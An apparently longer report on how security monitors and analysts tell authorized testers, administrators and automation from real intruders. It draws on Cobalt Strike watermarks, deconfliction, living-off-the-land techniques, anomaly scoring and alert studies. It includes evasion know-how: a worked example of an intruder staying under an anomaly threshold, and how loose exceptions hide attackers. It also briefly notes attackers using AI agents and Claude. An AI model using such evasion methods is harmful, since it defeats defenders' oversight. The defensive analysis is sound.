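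A gap of 17 points is weak evidence. If it is the difference in the share of incidents of each kind that include the tactic, a monitor that used the tactic alone to classify equal numbers of testers and attackers would be wrong at least 41.5% of the time.

The comparison is also biased because it covers only activity that set off Expel's alerts, so it probably underrepresents the most skillful red teams. Many of the attackers were spreading common malware to any machine they could reach, and red teams aren't usually hired to imitate that kind of adversary. The difference between the average detected test and the average detected attack therefore doesn't establish that an analyst could tell a good red team from the group it was copying.

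### Tools and licenses

Attack programs often leave recognizable file names or patterns of requests, known as signatures. Testers favor certain tools. Eight of Happe and Cito's twelve interviewees named the vulnerability scanner Nessus, seven the network mapper nmap, and five BloodHound, which charts routes to domain administrator rights. Nmap and BloodHound are free, so an intruder can use them as easily as a tester can.

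Newer tools have also spread from testers to attackers. ARTEX, an open-source framework that AI agents use to probe and break into networks, began as an offensive security project. According to Darktrace's *Agentic attacks in the wild* (2026), spies and financially motivated criminals have used it since at least August 2026. Attackers have also run open-source testing tools through the AI model Claude.

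A signature can also miss a tool used in an unfamiliar way. Secure ISS's *How Pen Testing Uncovered Two Attack Techniques Hiding in Plain Sight* describes a tester who ran code inside another program's process and misused a standard Windows utility. The company's SOC had rules for both techniques, but they did not detect the tester's variations.

A better-studied mark comes from Cobalt Strike, a commercial program for red teams, now sold by Fortra. It places a small program called a *beacon* on a compromised machine, which receives commands from a *team server*. Fortra vets its customers, and each licensed installation has a number, the *watermark* or Customer ID, that the software writes into the attack files it generates. Criminals often use cracked copies. Whoever cracks the program usually replaces the number with a fixed value, so many unrelated criminals share it.

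Hu (2022) published data in *Mining data from Cobalt Strike beacons* on 128,340 beacons from more than 24,000 team servers, collected between July 2018 and February 2022. He listed the 50 most common watermarks and advised readers to treat a beacon with any of them as most likely malicious. His team's investigations of real break-ins supported this advice, since the beacons they found carried watermarks already known to be bad. But nobody had labeled the beacons in the dataset as criminal or authorized, so the error rate of this advice cannot be calculated from the data. The collection also lacked well-hidden servers, and Hu found carefully cracked copies of Cobalt Strike difficult to recognize.

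A watermark known to come from cracked copies of Cobalt Strike is useful evidence of an intruder, but an unfamiliar one is poor evidence of a tester. The ransomware group Conti, for example, spent $60,000 to obtain a valid copy. *Rare Watermark Links Cobalt Strike 4.10 Team Servers to Ongoing Suspicious Activity* adds that watermarks are easy to forge and that a rare one may belong to either a red team or a new criminal campaign. Fortra's *License Authorization Files* explains how a legitimate team can give each server a different watermark so that nobody can link the servers to each other. The watermark does not appear in Cobalt Strike's network traffic, so an analyst can read it only from a copy of the beacon or of the small program that loads the beacon.

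Google uses the version number as another license-related mark. The Cyber Post reports that its researchers flag every version older than the current one, because pirated copies usually cannot be updated. This rule would also flag a tester who had put off an update.

These marks may apply to fewer intruders over time. According to Fortra's *Stopping Cybercriminals from Abusing Cobalt Strike*, the number of unauthorized copies in circulation fell by 80% in the two years after Fortra, Microsoft and a health-industry group began working against them in 2023. In July 2024, an international police operation flagged 690 internet addresses to service providers, and 593 of those addresses went offline. Some of the criminals who lost their copies have probably moved to tools without license numbers.

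### Source addresses

An address the testers have registered with the client can be strong evidence of an authorized test, although it is part of the scope record, not their behavior. At the US supercomputing center, Yang and colleagues recognized outside tests by the vendors' addresses.

A tester's source address is fairly hard for an intruder to copy. Replies to a forged address go to its real holder, so an intruder who wants a two-way connection has to control a machine that uses that address. The main weakness of this marker is that defenders often cannot use it, as in assumed-breach tests and covert exercises.

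### Noise, pace, hours and coverage

Noise is an unreliable way to tell testers from intruders. Testers risk less by being noisy, since nobody will arrest them, while an intruder who sets off alarms may lose his access. Yet Happe and Cito's interviewees called many automated attacks "too loud" for the early phases of an internal test, and criminals are often in too much of a hurry to be quiet. Kaspersky's *Anatomy of a Cyber World* (2026), a report on the company's cases, describes the fastest ransomware attacks as mostly noisy.

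In the same report, about half of the attacks that Kaspersky's incident responders investigated lasted hours or days, with a median of less than one day. A third lasted a month or more, with a median of 108 days, and the rest lasted weeks. Penetration tests and red-team exercises usually last for periods well within that range. An actor who goes from the first login to encrypting files in an afternoon is moving faster than most testers, but the encryption is stronger evidence of an attack than the speed.

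Testing hours vary by employer, and not everyone follows NIST's advice to test in the evening. Under GitLab's *Red Team Rules of Engagement*, the software company's red team generally avoids attacks on weekends and holidays so that it doesn't wake on-call staff. Someone who knows this rule can treat a Sunday attack as evidence that the red team isn't responsible, but the rule is public, so an intruder can choose to attack on a weekday instead.

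Broad coverage suggests a vulnerability assessment more than an intrusion, because the client wants to know about every weak machine and an intruder needs only one. It does not help distinguish red teams from intruders, since both pursue a single objective. An intruder can also imitate an assessment by running a scanner. The scan will attract attention, but analysts who expect a scheduled one may not investigate further.

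### What the actor does after getting in

Many testers stop once they have proved that they could get in. Donohue and Foss write that tests have time limits and a narrow scope, and often cover only small parts of an attack, while a real adversary continues toward a goal such as stealing data. They have an interest in stressing this difference, because they argue that customers should not blame a monitoring company for missing isolated actions in a test. But Expel's data support their claim, since Shank and Nahorney found no red-team incidents on endpoints in which anyone tested removing data.

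Restraint does not prove authorization, however. In 11.7% of Kaspersky's incident response cases, the attackers had installed persistence for later use but had not yet caused other damage. An analyst who took this restraint as a sign of a test would have left the attackers in place. Some tests also go beyond proving access. Under the European Commission's rules for threat-led tests, testers try to reach "flags", which are objectives chosen in advance in the systems that support a firm's critical functions. Flags can include particular data.

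Persistence, or keeping a way back in, should also be less common in tests, since a tester who has a week may not need it and will have to remove it afterward. Expel's SOC often saw attackers set it up on endpoints and never saw a red team do so. Shank and Nahorney suggest that testers may not include it in their routines or that their rules may forbid it. But persistence is a normal part of red teaming in Happe and Cito's interviews, and GitLab allows its red team to establish it on the laptops of employees who have volunteered. Persistence is therefore some evidence against a short test but very little against a red-team exercise. An intruder can also go without it, though he then risks losing access when somebody changes a password.

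Deliberate destruction is much stronger evidence of an intruder. The European Commission requires firms to ensure that their testers do not destroy equipment without authorization, alter data in an uncontrolled way or intentionally interrupt critical functions. The European Central Bank's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025), which covers tests of this kind, recommends that contracts also rule out blackmail and threatening or bribing employees. Attackers encrypted files in 39.4% of Kaspersky's incident response cases, which a tester would almost never do. An intruder who wants a ransom can hardly avoid doing this, but defenders see it only once the damage has begun. A crashed server is weaker evidence, because testers sometimes crash live systems by accident.

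Intruders also remove their tools, to avoid being traced, so cleanup doesn't reliably identify a tester. Unlike an intruder, a tester tells the company which accounts she compromised, but she does so in a report or a meeting that no monitor records. She may also clean up late. The ECB prefers testers to wait until they have gone through the attack with the defenders, which can be up to ten weeks after the attack ends. Until then, her backdoors may stay on the company's machines, as an intruder's would.

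The Commission's list of restoration measures also includes "scope and date kill switches", which stop a tester's program from running outside the permitted systems or period. A date switch would have stopped the password script that ran past midnight on Friday. A kill switch in a captured program is a hint that the program belongs to a tester, but an intruder could add one in a few lines of code.

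### Products that label activity as testing

Several security products apply labels such as "penetration testing" or "red team". The vendors' pages describe how the labels work but are not evidence of how often the labels are right.

Palo Alto Networks' *Penetration testing tool activity attempt* documents an alert that appears when a known testing tool sends a command to an online service. Its severity is informational, or medium if the command succeeds. The only investigative step on the page is to check whether a penetration test is under way, so the analyst has to determine whether the activity was authorized.

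*Simulated vs. Real Malware* (Thapa, 2024) describes simulated attacks that analysts at the security company Darktrace first identified as malicious. In January 2024, the analysts received many alerts about what looked like the same malware at several customers. The activity resembled Remcos, a program that gives an attacker full control of a Windows computer, and Darktrace's software automatically blocked some of the connections. The analysts then found that the traffic led to hostnames belonging to a company that sells simulated attacks. At one customer, they also found a username associated with the simulation, and the computer involved was tagged "Security Device".

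In Thapa's account, the network behavior led to the wrong answer, and the hostnames and the tag corrected it, yet she credits Darktrace's analysis of that behavior with telling simulated attacks from real ones. The hostnames are harder to exploit than the tag, because an intruder would need control of the simulation company's servers. An intruder who took over a computer tagged as a security device would benefit from the tag immediately.

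Kaspersky's analysts classify suspicious activity by a human as a targeted attack by default, and change the label to "Red Teaming" only when the customer confirms it was legitimate. According to Kaspersky's *High-severity incidents at a minimum*, human-driven attacks made up about 23% of its high-severity incidents in 2025, and confirmed exercises slightly more than 23%. So if an analyst there knows only that an incident is high-severity and that a person is behind it, it is about equally likely to be an attack or an exercise.

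The share of incidents that come from red teams can vary within a single company's network. In Expel's data, red teams accounted for 32.2% of cloud incidents, but cloud systems produced only 2.5% of all incidents.

All such figures probably undercount tests. Red Canary's *Defense validation testing* reports that 27% of the company's customers ran some kind of test in 2023, and describes its statistics as minimums because they depend on customers confirming tests. Unconfirmed tests are counted as attacks. If Expel's data contain many of these, red teams and attackers may differ more than the measurements show.

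### Asking whose action it was

Eye Security's *Stories from the SOC* (July 2025) describes a case that analysts resolved with a phone call. On a Monday afternoon, Microsoft's endpoint software alerted the company's SOC to suspicious scripts and to someone manually moving between machines. The person was trying to extract the parts of the Windows registry that hold password data and to run CrackMapExec, a tool for attacking Windows networks. Eye Security describes these as classic steps in stealing passwords and gaining higher privileges.

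The analysts could have cut the machines off from the network, but that would have disrupted the customer's business if the activity was legitimate. They phoned the customer instead, who confirmed a scheduled penetration test of its Active Directory servers. The published account describes nothing in the activity itself that pointed to a test. Eye Security says its incident responders would have stepped in within minutes if the customer had been unreachable or unable to verify the activity.

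In a procedure security teams call *deconfliction*, someone asks the organizers of a test whether a particular action was part of the test, and the organizers compare the action's time, source and target with the testers' log.

GitLab has published its procedure for checking whether suspicious activity is the work of its red team. Security directors and more senior staff can ask in a private chat channel called "is-this-the-redteam", and other managers can submit a form. When a question arrives in the channel, the red team pauses all covert activity until it can give a definite answer. If the activity was not the team's, the person who asked can keep the exercise on hold until the incident is over. If it was, the organizers follow a plan they made beforehand. They may continue in secret while an insider keeps the response from going too far, reveal the exercise and carry on openly, admit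 to one action and give up the machines involved, or stop altogether.

Someone who keeps opening new files after the testers have paused is probably not one of them. An automatic connection from a program the testers left behind is less informative, because it might continue whether or not anyone is at the keyboard.

### Tests that the defenders do not know about

Tests under the ECB's TIBER-EU framework and the EU's 2022 law on digital resilience, known as DORA, deliberately rule out the easiest form of deconfliction, which is to give every analyst the testers' names, dates and addresses. Analysts who had been warned would be unusually alert, and they could look up the test instead of investigating. The firm would then learn little about whether its staff can recognize and stop an attack.

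The firm therefore gives information about the test to a small control team, whose members can reach the people at the top of its incident-response chain. The control team must learn of every detection. If the defenders' response escalates, the team steps in where necessary, for example before they report the "attack" to the police or an outside response team. The testers also watch the defenders and tell the control team when the testing may have been noticed. Someone other than the analysts reading the trace still compares the activity with the scope record.

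Under the ECB framework, an exercise can continue after the testers are detected. If an employee has identified them beyond doubt, the control team can propose a way to continue in secret, which the authority's test manager must approve. As a last resort, testers and defenders can continue together. The framework also allows the head of the control team to suspend the exercise if a real break-in is discovered during the test.

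### How deconfliction fails

Sometimes nobody the analysts can reach knows about the test. In the Secure ISS case, neither the customer's IT department nor the SOC had been told. The analysts raised a priority incident and worked with the customer to isolate machines and disable an account before anyone confirmed that the activity was authorized. This was reasonable given what they knew, but it interfered with the test. Red Canary doesn't require customers to announce their tests either. According to its *Security Testing*, if a test leads to a hands-on response, the company's responders will take every available action, including isolating machines and deleting files. TrustedSec's *Red Team Engagement Guide* warns that discovering a tester's device on the network can quickly cause panic, and recommends including the SOC manager in the planning.

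The opposite mistake is to take a real intruder for the tester. Expel's *6 things to do before you bring in a red team* reports that the company has seen a real attack take place during an authorized assessment. Wirespeed, another security vendor, calls the presence of both in one network "cohabitation". It argues that state-sponsored hackers, like criminals, now copy red teams and would benefit from being mistaken for one. Neither company gives a figure for how often analysts dismiss a real attack as a test.

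Palo Alto instructs analysts to check whether a test is under way, but that is not enough to close the case safely. The analyst also has to find out whether the testers took this action on this machine at this time.

Marks that identify testers can also help an intruder pass as one. Some testers add a fixed header, a line of text, to each request they send to a website so that the client can recognize their traffic, but anyone who sees one of these requests can copy the header. An approved IP address is harder to misuse, but if the testers rented it from a cloud provider, another customer may receive it after they leave. If the client forgot to delete the exception for that address, it would then let the new customer through. The client can limit this risk by giving every exception an end date, and can also check each action against the testers' log.

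The log depends on testers recording everything they do. GitLab can compare it with data from the monitoring software on its employees' laptops, which should capture the red team's commands as it would an intruder's.

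## Administration and automation that set off intrusion alarms

A penetration test ends after days or weeks, but administrators, backup jobs and scanners are active all year, and much of what they do would be alarming if a stranger did it. Unlike red teams, they resemble intruders unintentionally, because controlling many machines from one place takes similar steps whoever does it.

### Routine work that resembles an intrusion

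The table pairs each of five kinds of routine work with something an intruder might do in the same way. A port is a numbered channel through which a machine accepts network connections.

| Routine work | What the trace contains | What an intruder does in the same way |
|---|---|---|
| Remote administration | One computer runs commands on another with administrator rights | Moves from a captured machine to the next |
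| Configuration management | One server changes settings and installs programs on every machine | Spreads malware |
| Backup | One account reads nearly every file and copies it elsewhere | Collects data to steal |
| Vulnerability scanning | One address tries many ports on many machines, sometimes with default passwords | Looks for a way in |
| Deployment pipeline | An automated account fetches passwords, logs in to many servers and starts a new program | Installs a backdoor with stolen credentials |

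A deployment pipeline, the chain of scripts that tests and installs new software, is especially hard to tell from an attack. Its purpose is to run code that the servers have never run before, and it needs powerful credentials to do so. A backup can also contain the data a thief wants. For example, a full copy of a domain controller, the server that checks passwords for a Windows domain, includes the database of every user's scrambled password.

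Scripts are easier to describe in advance than an administrator's work, which depends on what has broken that day. A backup job, for example, should run at the same hour, from the same server and under the same account. CISA's *Joint Guidance Identifying and Mitigating LOTL* (2024), written with US and foreign partners, recommends that companies document these limits for each automated tool. Otherwise, it warns, scanners and service accounts (accounts used by programs) can "drown analysts in log events".

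### Living off the land

Intruders exploit the resemblance by using programs already on the victim's machines. Security specialists call this *living off the land*, the "LOTL" in the guidance's title. The programs carry their maker's digital signature, so checks for known malware don't flag them, and intruders don't have to write their own.

One of CISA's examples is ntdsutil, Microsoft's maintenance program for the Active Directory database. An administrator can use it to take a snapshot of the database. State-sponsored intruders have taken the same kind of snapshot and then copied out the file that holds the hashed passwords, which can give them control of the whole domain. A rule that searches the logs for `activate instance ntds` may miss the command, because the program also accepts the abbreviation `ac i ntds`. CISA still considers the command worth investigating, since many companies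 would seldom need to run it. It suggests checking which account ran the command, whether that account normally does such work, and whether data left the network afterward.

PsExec, a Microsoft tool that runs commands on other machines, is harder to judge because many administrators use it regularly. CISA's red teams often use tools already present on the systems they test, and the agency reports that defenders rarely notice. Many of those defenders had no record of normal behavior to compare with the red team's, so their failures don't show that better-prepared defenders would also fail. However, CISA says that even well-run organizations find it difficult to distinguish this activity from legitimate administration.

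The guidance came out alongside an advisory in which CISA (2024) warned that Volt Typhoon, a group that works for the Chinese state, was living off the land in US critical infrastructure networks so that it could disrupt them in a future crisis. An intruder with that aim may have no reason to encrypt or delete anything for a long time, so the strongest behavioral signs of an attack would be missing. A newer advisory from CISA and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, summarized by Executive Gov, covers the covert networks of hacked devices associated with Volt Typhoon and similar groups. An intruder who connects through such a device can avoid showing a suspicious foreign address.

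Criminals also abuse remote monitoring and management (RMM) software, which IT departments use to control employees' computers from a distance. The security company Huntress found such abuse in 45% of its endpoint incidents in the first quarter of 2026, according to *How RMM abuse gives attackers a way in* (Markovic, 2026). *Phishing Abuses RMM Tools for Persistent Access* (Raghavan, Kannan and Chakri, 2026) describes campaigns in which attackers used one legitimate RMM product, MSP360, to install another, ScreenConnect, which gave them a backup way in. The second program might not stand out at a company whose own IT staff use ScreenConnect.

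The Hacker News' *Threat Actors Don’t Want Better Attacks. They Want Repeatable Ones* (2026) gives a still higher figure, with built-in operating system tools appearing in 84% of the high-severity incidents recorded by the security company Bitdefender. Both percentages describe incidents, so they indicate only how often attackers use these tools. A monitor would also need data on how often administrators use them.

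### How behavior analytics scores an account

If intruders and administrators use the same programs, a monitor can check whether a particular account normally uses them the way it is using them now. *User and entity behavior analytics* (UEBA) software learns what is normal for each user or machine and scores departures from it. Products use different statistics, but a simple version has four parts.

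The first is a *baseline*. For each account, the software records a few daily measures over, say, the previous 30 days, such as the number of machines the account logs in to and the amount of data it reads. It then calculates each measure's average and standard deviation, which indicates how far a typical day falls from the average.

The second is a *peer group*, a set of accounts whose users have similar jobs. A new account has no history, so the software uses the group's baseline instead. Comparison with peers can also explain a change that looks strange for one person, as when every accountant works late at the end of the quarter.

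The third is an *anomaly score*. In this version, the software takes each measure that is above its average, calculates how many standard deviations above it is, and adds up the results. The fourth is a *threshold*, the score at which the software raises an alert, which is 6 here.

In the invented example below, a company's developers have just introduced a deployment job that runs under the new account svc-deploy. On the same day, a patient intruder is using the password of an administrator, ops-07. He works during the administrator's usual hours, uses programs the administrator uses, and adds only a little to the administrator's activity. An "unfamiliar" program is one that nobody in the peer group ran in the previous month. Each baseline gives the average and the standard deviation.

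| Measure for the day | svc-deploy | Peer baseline | Score | ops-07 | Own baseline | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines logged in to | 80 | 20 ± 10 | 6 | 7 | 5 ± 2 | 1 |
| Gigabytes read | 12 | 4 ± 2 | 4 | 2.5 | 2 ± 0.5 | 1 |
| Unfamiliar programs | 4 | 1 ± 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 ± 1 | 0 |
| **Total** | | | **13** | | | **2** |

The software raises an alert about the deployment job but not about the intruder. If the intruder accounts for half a gigabyte of the data read each day, he can copy ten gigabytes in twenty working days without his score ever rising.

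A threshold of 2 would catch the intruder, but if one ordinary account in twenty reaches that score on a given day, a company with 2,000 accounts would get about 100 alerts a day, and the deployment job would still rank above him. Waiting doesn't help either, because the software keeps updating its baselines. These updates eventually stop it from reporting the deployment job, but after a month they will also have included the intruder's two extra machines in the average for ops-07, and his score for that measure will fall to zero.

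The error in this example occurs because an anomaly score estimates only one of the two probabilities in a likelihood ratio, the probability that an authorized actor would produce the activity. It bases that estimate on past behavior, so new authorized work gets a low probability even when an attacker would be very unlikely to do it. An intruder's activity can get a high probability if he copies the account's owner.

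UEBA should work better when the stolen account belongs to someone with a narrow job. CISA notes that an ordinary business user typically never opens a command prompt, so a payroll clerk's account that suddenly lists the domain administrators would stand out. The agency also recommends recording the order in which programs usually run, because familiar programs running in an unusual order may be a warning sign. A patient intruder can avoid some of these signs, but only by giving up actions he might need.

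CISA recommends UEBA without giving a false positive rate. The evidence from users is discouraging but limited. One lead analyst told Alahmadi and colleagues that tools which learn what is normal have "a lot of false alarms", because people don't do the same things every day. The researchers also cite a 2019 survey by the training organization SANS, which found general dissatisfaction with machine-learning security tools, partly because they produced frequent false positives and needed so much attention from skilled staff. Only two of the twenty practitioners in the researchers' own survey used such tools. These reports can't establish how often a current UEBA product is wrong, which would depend on the company's threshold and how often its systems change.

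### Four years of alerts at a supercomputing center

The causes of alarms from ordinary detection rules are better documented. Yang and colleagues obtained 115.6 million network alerts from the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA) at the University of Illinois. Zeek, an open-source network traffic monitor, generated the alerts between April 2018 and July 2022, with a gap of several months in 2020. The center has more than 17,000 active users and a SOC of nine people.

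In the first part of the period, the SOC received about 135,000 alerts a day. By the second part, which began in December 2020, it had improved its rules, and the number had fallen to about 25,000. It had also introduced a system that automatically blocks addresses whose activity matches patterns the SOC considers reliable signs of an attack. The system left nearly 14,000 alerts a day unhandled, or about 1,500 for each member of the SOC, even if all nine worked every day.

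Yang and colleagues analyzed the causes of the 14.4 million alerts from the second part.

| Cause | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Benign triggers | 7.06 million | 48.9% |
| Failed attack attempts | 3.95 million | 27.4% |
| Unknown | 3.42 million | 23.7% |
| Successful attacks | 1,114 | 0.01% |

The shares for failed attempts and benign triggers are minimums, because some of the unknown alerts probably belong in those groups. The researchers and two of the center's analysts identified benign triggers by going through each category of alert and writing conservative rules, often after asking users or administrators what a machine was for.

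The 48.9% includes alerts that nobody would mistake for an intrusion. About 2.55 million were for logging failures, and almost 139,000 were for a new range of addresses on the network. Without these, benign triggers make up about 30% of all alerts.

Most of the remainder came from outside penetration tests and compliance audits, which caused 2.69 million alerts, or 19% of the total. The number of tests is hard to infer from this figure, since 92% of these alerts concerned Log4j, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in late 2021. Real attackers were searching for the same flaw. The researchers identified the tests by the vendors' known addresses. Their result shows that a scope record can explain millions of alerts, but it doesn't show that anyone could have recognized the tests by behavior.

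Another 1.4 million alerts came from websites with outside domain names on the center's own machines. The rule that raised them was meant to detect compromised computers, but the center hosts such sites for joint projects with other institutions. Scheduled internal scans caused about 195,000 more alerts, which the researchers identified from a list of the scanners' addresses.

The list was incomplete. Another 384 internal addresses had set off scanning alerts, and the researchers initially had to classify them as unknown. Some turned out to belong to web crawlers, and others to legitimate scanners that different departments had set up without properly informing the SOC. SOC members had also failed to document some of their own scanners, including the test scanner that had looked like the center's most persistent attacker.

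Benign activity, documented or not, also triggered the automatic blocking system. The system handled 44.9% of the alerts, and Yang and colleagues later attributed 17.5% of all alerts to benign activity that it had blocked. So about 39% of the alerts it acted on were benign, although its designers meant it to act only on clear signs of an attack. Blocking an outside tester's scan may do little harm, but a company that blocked its own deployment pipeline could stop its software from working.

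These proportions come from one research center with an unusually open network, and they exclude endpoint alerts. A bank that allows few outside connections might see far fewer failed attacks. The very small share of alerts from successful attacks is also less informative than it looks, because a single incident produced 1,101 of those 1,114 alerts. The share would have been even smaller if the attacker in that incident had been quieter.

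### Three attacks with rare combinations of alerts

Yang and colleagues also found some evidence that behavior can distinguish successful attacks from other activity that sets off alerts. They ranked the types of alert by rarity and gave rarer types more points. Each machine's rareness score for a day was the total points for every type it had set off. They could calculate this score for three of the eleven successful attacks, and all three scored unusually high compared with machines that had only benign triggers, failed attacks or unexplained alerts.

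The largest of the three began in November 2021, when an attacker found a database server on which one user name had no password. He connected at 03:42 and downloaded three files two minutes later, without setting off an alert. Alerts began when the server scanned 250 outside machines within five seconds. It then attempted more than a thousand logins on other websites. The server produced 1,100 alerts in four hours, compared with an average of 0.14 for a machine at the center. An analyst noticed at 07:11 and disconnected it. The researchers note that the attack might have been difficult to detect if the attacker had stayed quiet after getting in.

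In the second case, attackers used an open port to flood other machines with traffic, which triggered 12 alerts. In the third, a member of the center used an internal account to mine cryptocurrency, against the center's policy. This triggered only one alert, from a rule the SOC had added after an earlier mining case. Such a rule can rely on behavior alone if the center never permits mining, because there is then no authorized mining to confuse with a violation.

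Catching three attacks out of three is weak evidence that a method is reliable, because a method that catches 37% of attacks would do the same about one time in twenty (0.37³ ≈ 0.05). This calculation also assumes that the researchers chose the measure in advance, but they tried several and presented those that separated the groups best. Only the database attack stood out on one of the other measures, the regularity of a machine's daily number of alerts.

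The three scored attacks also include none of the intrusions that are hardest to recognize, in which an outsider uses a stolen account. Seven of the eleven attackers got in through existing user accounts, and this was the most common way in over the center's past twenty years. Several of the stolen-account attacks produced no relevant network alerts, so the method would have nothing to score.

The paper plots the groups but also doesn't report how many harmless machines have equally rare combinations. Suppose 5,000 machines set off some alert each day and the rarest 1% count as suspicious. That would be 50 machines a day, or 28,900 over the 578-day period, to find three attacks. An analyst could still use the score to decide which alerts to read first, as Yang and colleagues propose. The cases support trying that, at least for attackers who set off alerts after they get in, but they don't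 support closing an alert because its score is low.

### How analysts judge these alarms

The figure in the title of *99% False Positives* is one analyst's estimate for the alarms in his SOC. Alahmadi and colleagues did not measure the rate, and other practitioners' estimates varied widely. One survey respondent said 1 in 100 investigated alerts was a real threat, and another said 50 in 200 were legitimate. Fourteen of the 20 respondents agreed that their tools frequently produce false positives.

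The interviews suggest that much of the disagreement is about what counts as a false alarm. One rule correctly found outdated versions of Java, which many companies had all over their networks. An engineer said that whether to call an alarm false when the client already knows about its cause depends on how you define the term. The researchers conclude that most of the 99% of alarms that were supposedly false were benign triggers.

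Analysts needed to know about the client. One team investigated heavy traffic from a client to another company before finding out that the client had recently bought it. Another was alarmed when a network went quiet on a Friday, because it had overlooked that the client's country had a different working week. Some analysts could not see the network diagrams because the client had classified them.

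Analysts who lack such knowledge also have reasons to report too much. Interviewees at companies that monitor other firms' networks said that staff passed on many doubtful alarms because they were afraid of missing something. The client then has to work out which of its own administrators was responsible.

Moosmann and colleagues had twelve analysts each judge six cases, four of which were false alarms. The analysts were right in 60 of 72 decisions, or 83%. Dismissing every case would have scored 67%, and the analysts did better because they recognized the real threats in 19 of 24 decisions. In the other five, they dismissed the threat or gave no answer. They were right in 41 of 48 decisions about false alarms.

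The analysts were much worse at giving reasons, and only 22 of the 60 correct decisions came with an adequate explanation. The gap was clearest in a case where developers' computers had made outside connections. Eleven analysts correctly dismissed it, but only one explained why. He wrote "developer test", referring to a firewall rule that allowed this activity for developers. Another wrote "download Ubuntu", referring to a free operating system. This described the behavior accurately, but this SOC would normally treat such a download as a real alarm because it could conceal an attack. The activity was harmless because the firewall rule allowed it, which the second analyst had not mentioned.

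Moosmann and colleagues think that many of the analysts relied on intuition, and some analysts confirmed that they had gone by what felt normal. The researchers acknowledge that other explanations are possible. The analysts had about five minutes per case and may have known more than they wrote down, and one of the three graders initially found even "developer test" too vague. Experience did not reliably help. One participant with more than ten years in IT gave some of the weakest reasons. The best performers compared several log fields with the database of the company's machines. Many participants complained that information was missing when it was available in that database.

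Instinct may be enough for an analyst to close one alarm. But if the analyst records only that the activity looked normal, the next analyst has to start again, and nobody can safely write a rule to suppress the alarm, because the rule has to specify what the company allows.

### Allowlists and change tickets

Companies usually record permission for routine work in two ways. An *allowlist* names accounts, addresses or programs that a monitor should accept, which suits recurring work such as a nightly backup. A *change ticket* describes a particular job, such as replacing a server, including who will do it, on which systems and when. Both can serve as scope records.

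Analysts at NCSA provided a list of special services that the SOC allowed to behave unusually, such as those that move large amounts of data around the network. The list accounted for only 260 of the seven million benign triggers. For most of the rest, Yang and colleagues had to match alerts to other lists, several of which they compiled by hand. They recommend that SOCs document permitted exceptions more systematically.

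Tickets have the same weakness. Fifteen of the twenty practitioners in Alahmadi and colleagues' survey agreed that keeping up with changes to a network is difficult but necessary for judging alerts. Sometimes the client doesn't know about a change either. One interviewee described asking a client why a server had gone quiet, and the client had to go and check. CISA blames the separation between security and IT staff, and reports that investigations at large organizations can take several months, during which an intruder extends his access.

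An overly broad exception can hide an intruder, which can do more damage than the unnecessary alert caused by a missing one. CISA's red teams often find exceptions for PsExec that administrators requested because they use the program in their work. These exceptions cover anyone who runs it, and intruders use it to move between machines unnoticed. Other organizations accept all traffic from a cloud provider's addresses, which anyone can rent, including criminals.

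Stale entries can have the same effect, for example when a retired scanner's address passes to another machine. An intruder may also be able to look up what the defenders ignore. Sysmon, a Microsoft program that records activity on Windows machines, by default stores its rules where any user can read them.

What an exception hides depends on its wording, as the invented trace from the payroll server shows. At 02:26, the account svc-backup logs in to PAY-02 from the workstation WS-114. Suppose the real backup runs from a dedicated server every night between 01:00 and 03:00. An exception for svc-backup alone would hide everything from line 6 onward. Limiting it to those hours and that destination would change nothing, because the login matches both. An exception that also required the backup server as the source would leave the login visible, because it came from WS-114.

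The narrower exception would also produce an alert about the administrator who was replacing the payroll server that night. His change ticket could resolve the alert if it listed his account, the workstation, the server and the hours. But the same ticket would cover an intruder who had taken over WS-114 and acted during those hours. The narrower exception also wouldn't stop an intruder who had taken over the backup server. CISA warns that service accounts attract intruders because they often have more privileges than they need and don't use multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password.

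A company can reduce this risk by limiting what each account can do, as well as which of the account's actions it overlooks. CISA recommends *just-in-time access*, in which an administrator receives elevated rights only for a specific need and a limited period. Somebody who stole the password for ops-07 would then have to request administrator rights before opening the command shell at 02:19, or wait until the real owner had been granted them. The SOC could check the record of a request with the owner. An intruder who waited would leave no such record, but could use the rights only during the hours when the owner was most likely to notice him.

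## Experiments in which people did the same task with different intent

Researchers cannot isolate the effect of intent using records from real networks, because people with different intentions usually also do different tasks. Red teams in Expel's data went after credentials more often than attackers did, but the cause could have been what the clients had ordered, which machines each group reached, or how skilled its members were. Similarly, the trace of an administrator replacing a server differs from a thief's partly because the two are doing different tasks.

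In a fair test, participants have the same task, access, equipment and time, and differ only in what they mean to do with the result. Researchers must also assign these intentions at random, because if volunteers could choose, bolder or more skilled people might prefer to play the thief, and the test would partly measure boldness or skill. Random assignment spreads such traits across the groups, so a difference too large to be luck must come from the instructions.

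### MITRE's first experiment

Caputo, Stephens and colleagues (2009), in *Human Behavior, Insider Threat, and Awareness*, describe an experiment at MITRE, a US research organization, that randomly assigned 61 employees to a malicious or a benign role. In both scenarios, the participant had fallen on hard times. In the malicious scenario, the participant had accepted a better-paid job with a new employer, who wanted inside information about a sensitive contract. In the benign scenario, the participant was researching a topic for a high-profile team and would earn a promotion and a raise for excellent work. Each participant got a monitored laptop and had ten hours, spread over seven days, to search the company's internal network and the internet and hand in the findings on a CD.

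The researchers told all participants that the study was a test of software against keystroke loggers. They needed this cover story mainly for the benign group, because asking people not to behave maliciously would have revealed what the study was about. The person who ran the sessions didn't know the hypotheses either, so the study was double-blind. After the debriefing, the researchers excluded a few people who had guessed the purpose or not completed the task properly.

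The malicious participants delivered an average of 375 megabytes, compared with 69 for the benign participants. The malicious group ran more searches, downloaded as many documents on the topic as they could find and tended to hand them over whole. The benign group gathered less and spent time organizing it. Malicious participants also split the work into more sessions and opened a search engine's stored copies of pages instead of the pages themselves. They avoided searching for the details they wanted and looked through project sites and colleagues' shared folders instead. Caputo and colleagues interpret some of this as an attempt to evade the monitoring, and found no significant signs of evasion in the benign group.

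This is good evidence that intent can change behavior when the task stays the same, but it doesn't show how often a monitor would be wrong. The report gives averages without the spread around them, and a few people who copied everything they could find could have raised a group's average a good deal. Calculating a likelihood ratio would require the share of each group that copied more than some limit, such as 200 megabytes.

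The difference in volume also depends on what each role needed. A thief can copy everything and let his new employer sort it, while an employee seeking a promotion needs to give a well-organized answer. An honest employee who had to give an auditor a complete archive would also copy everything.

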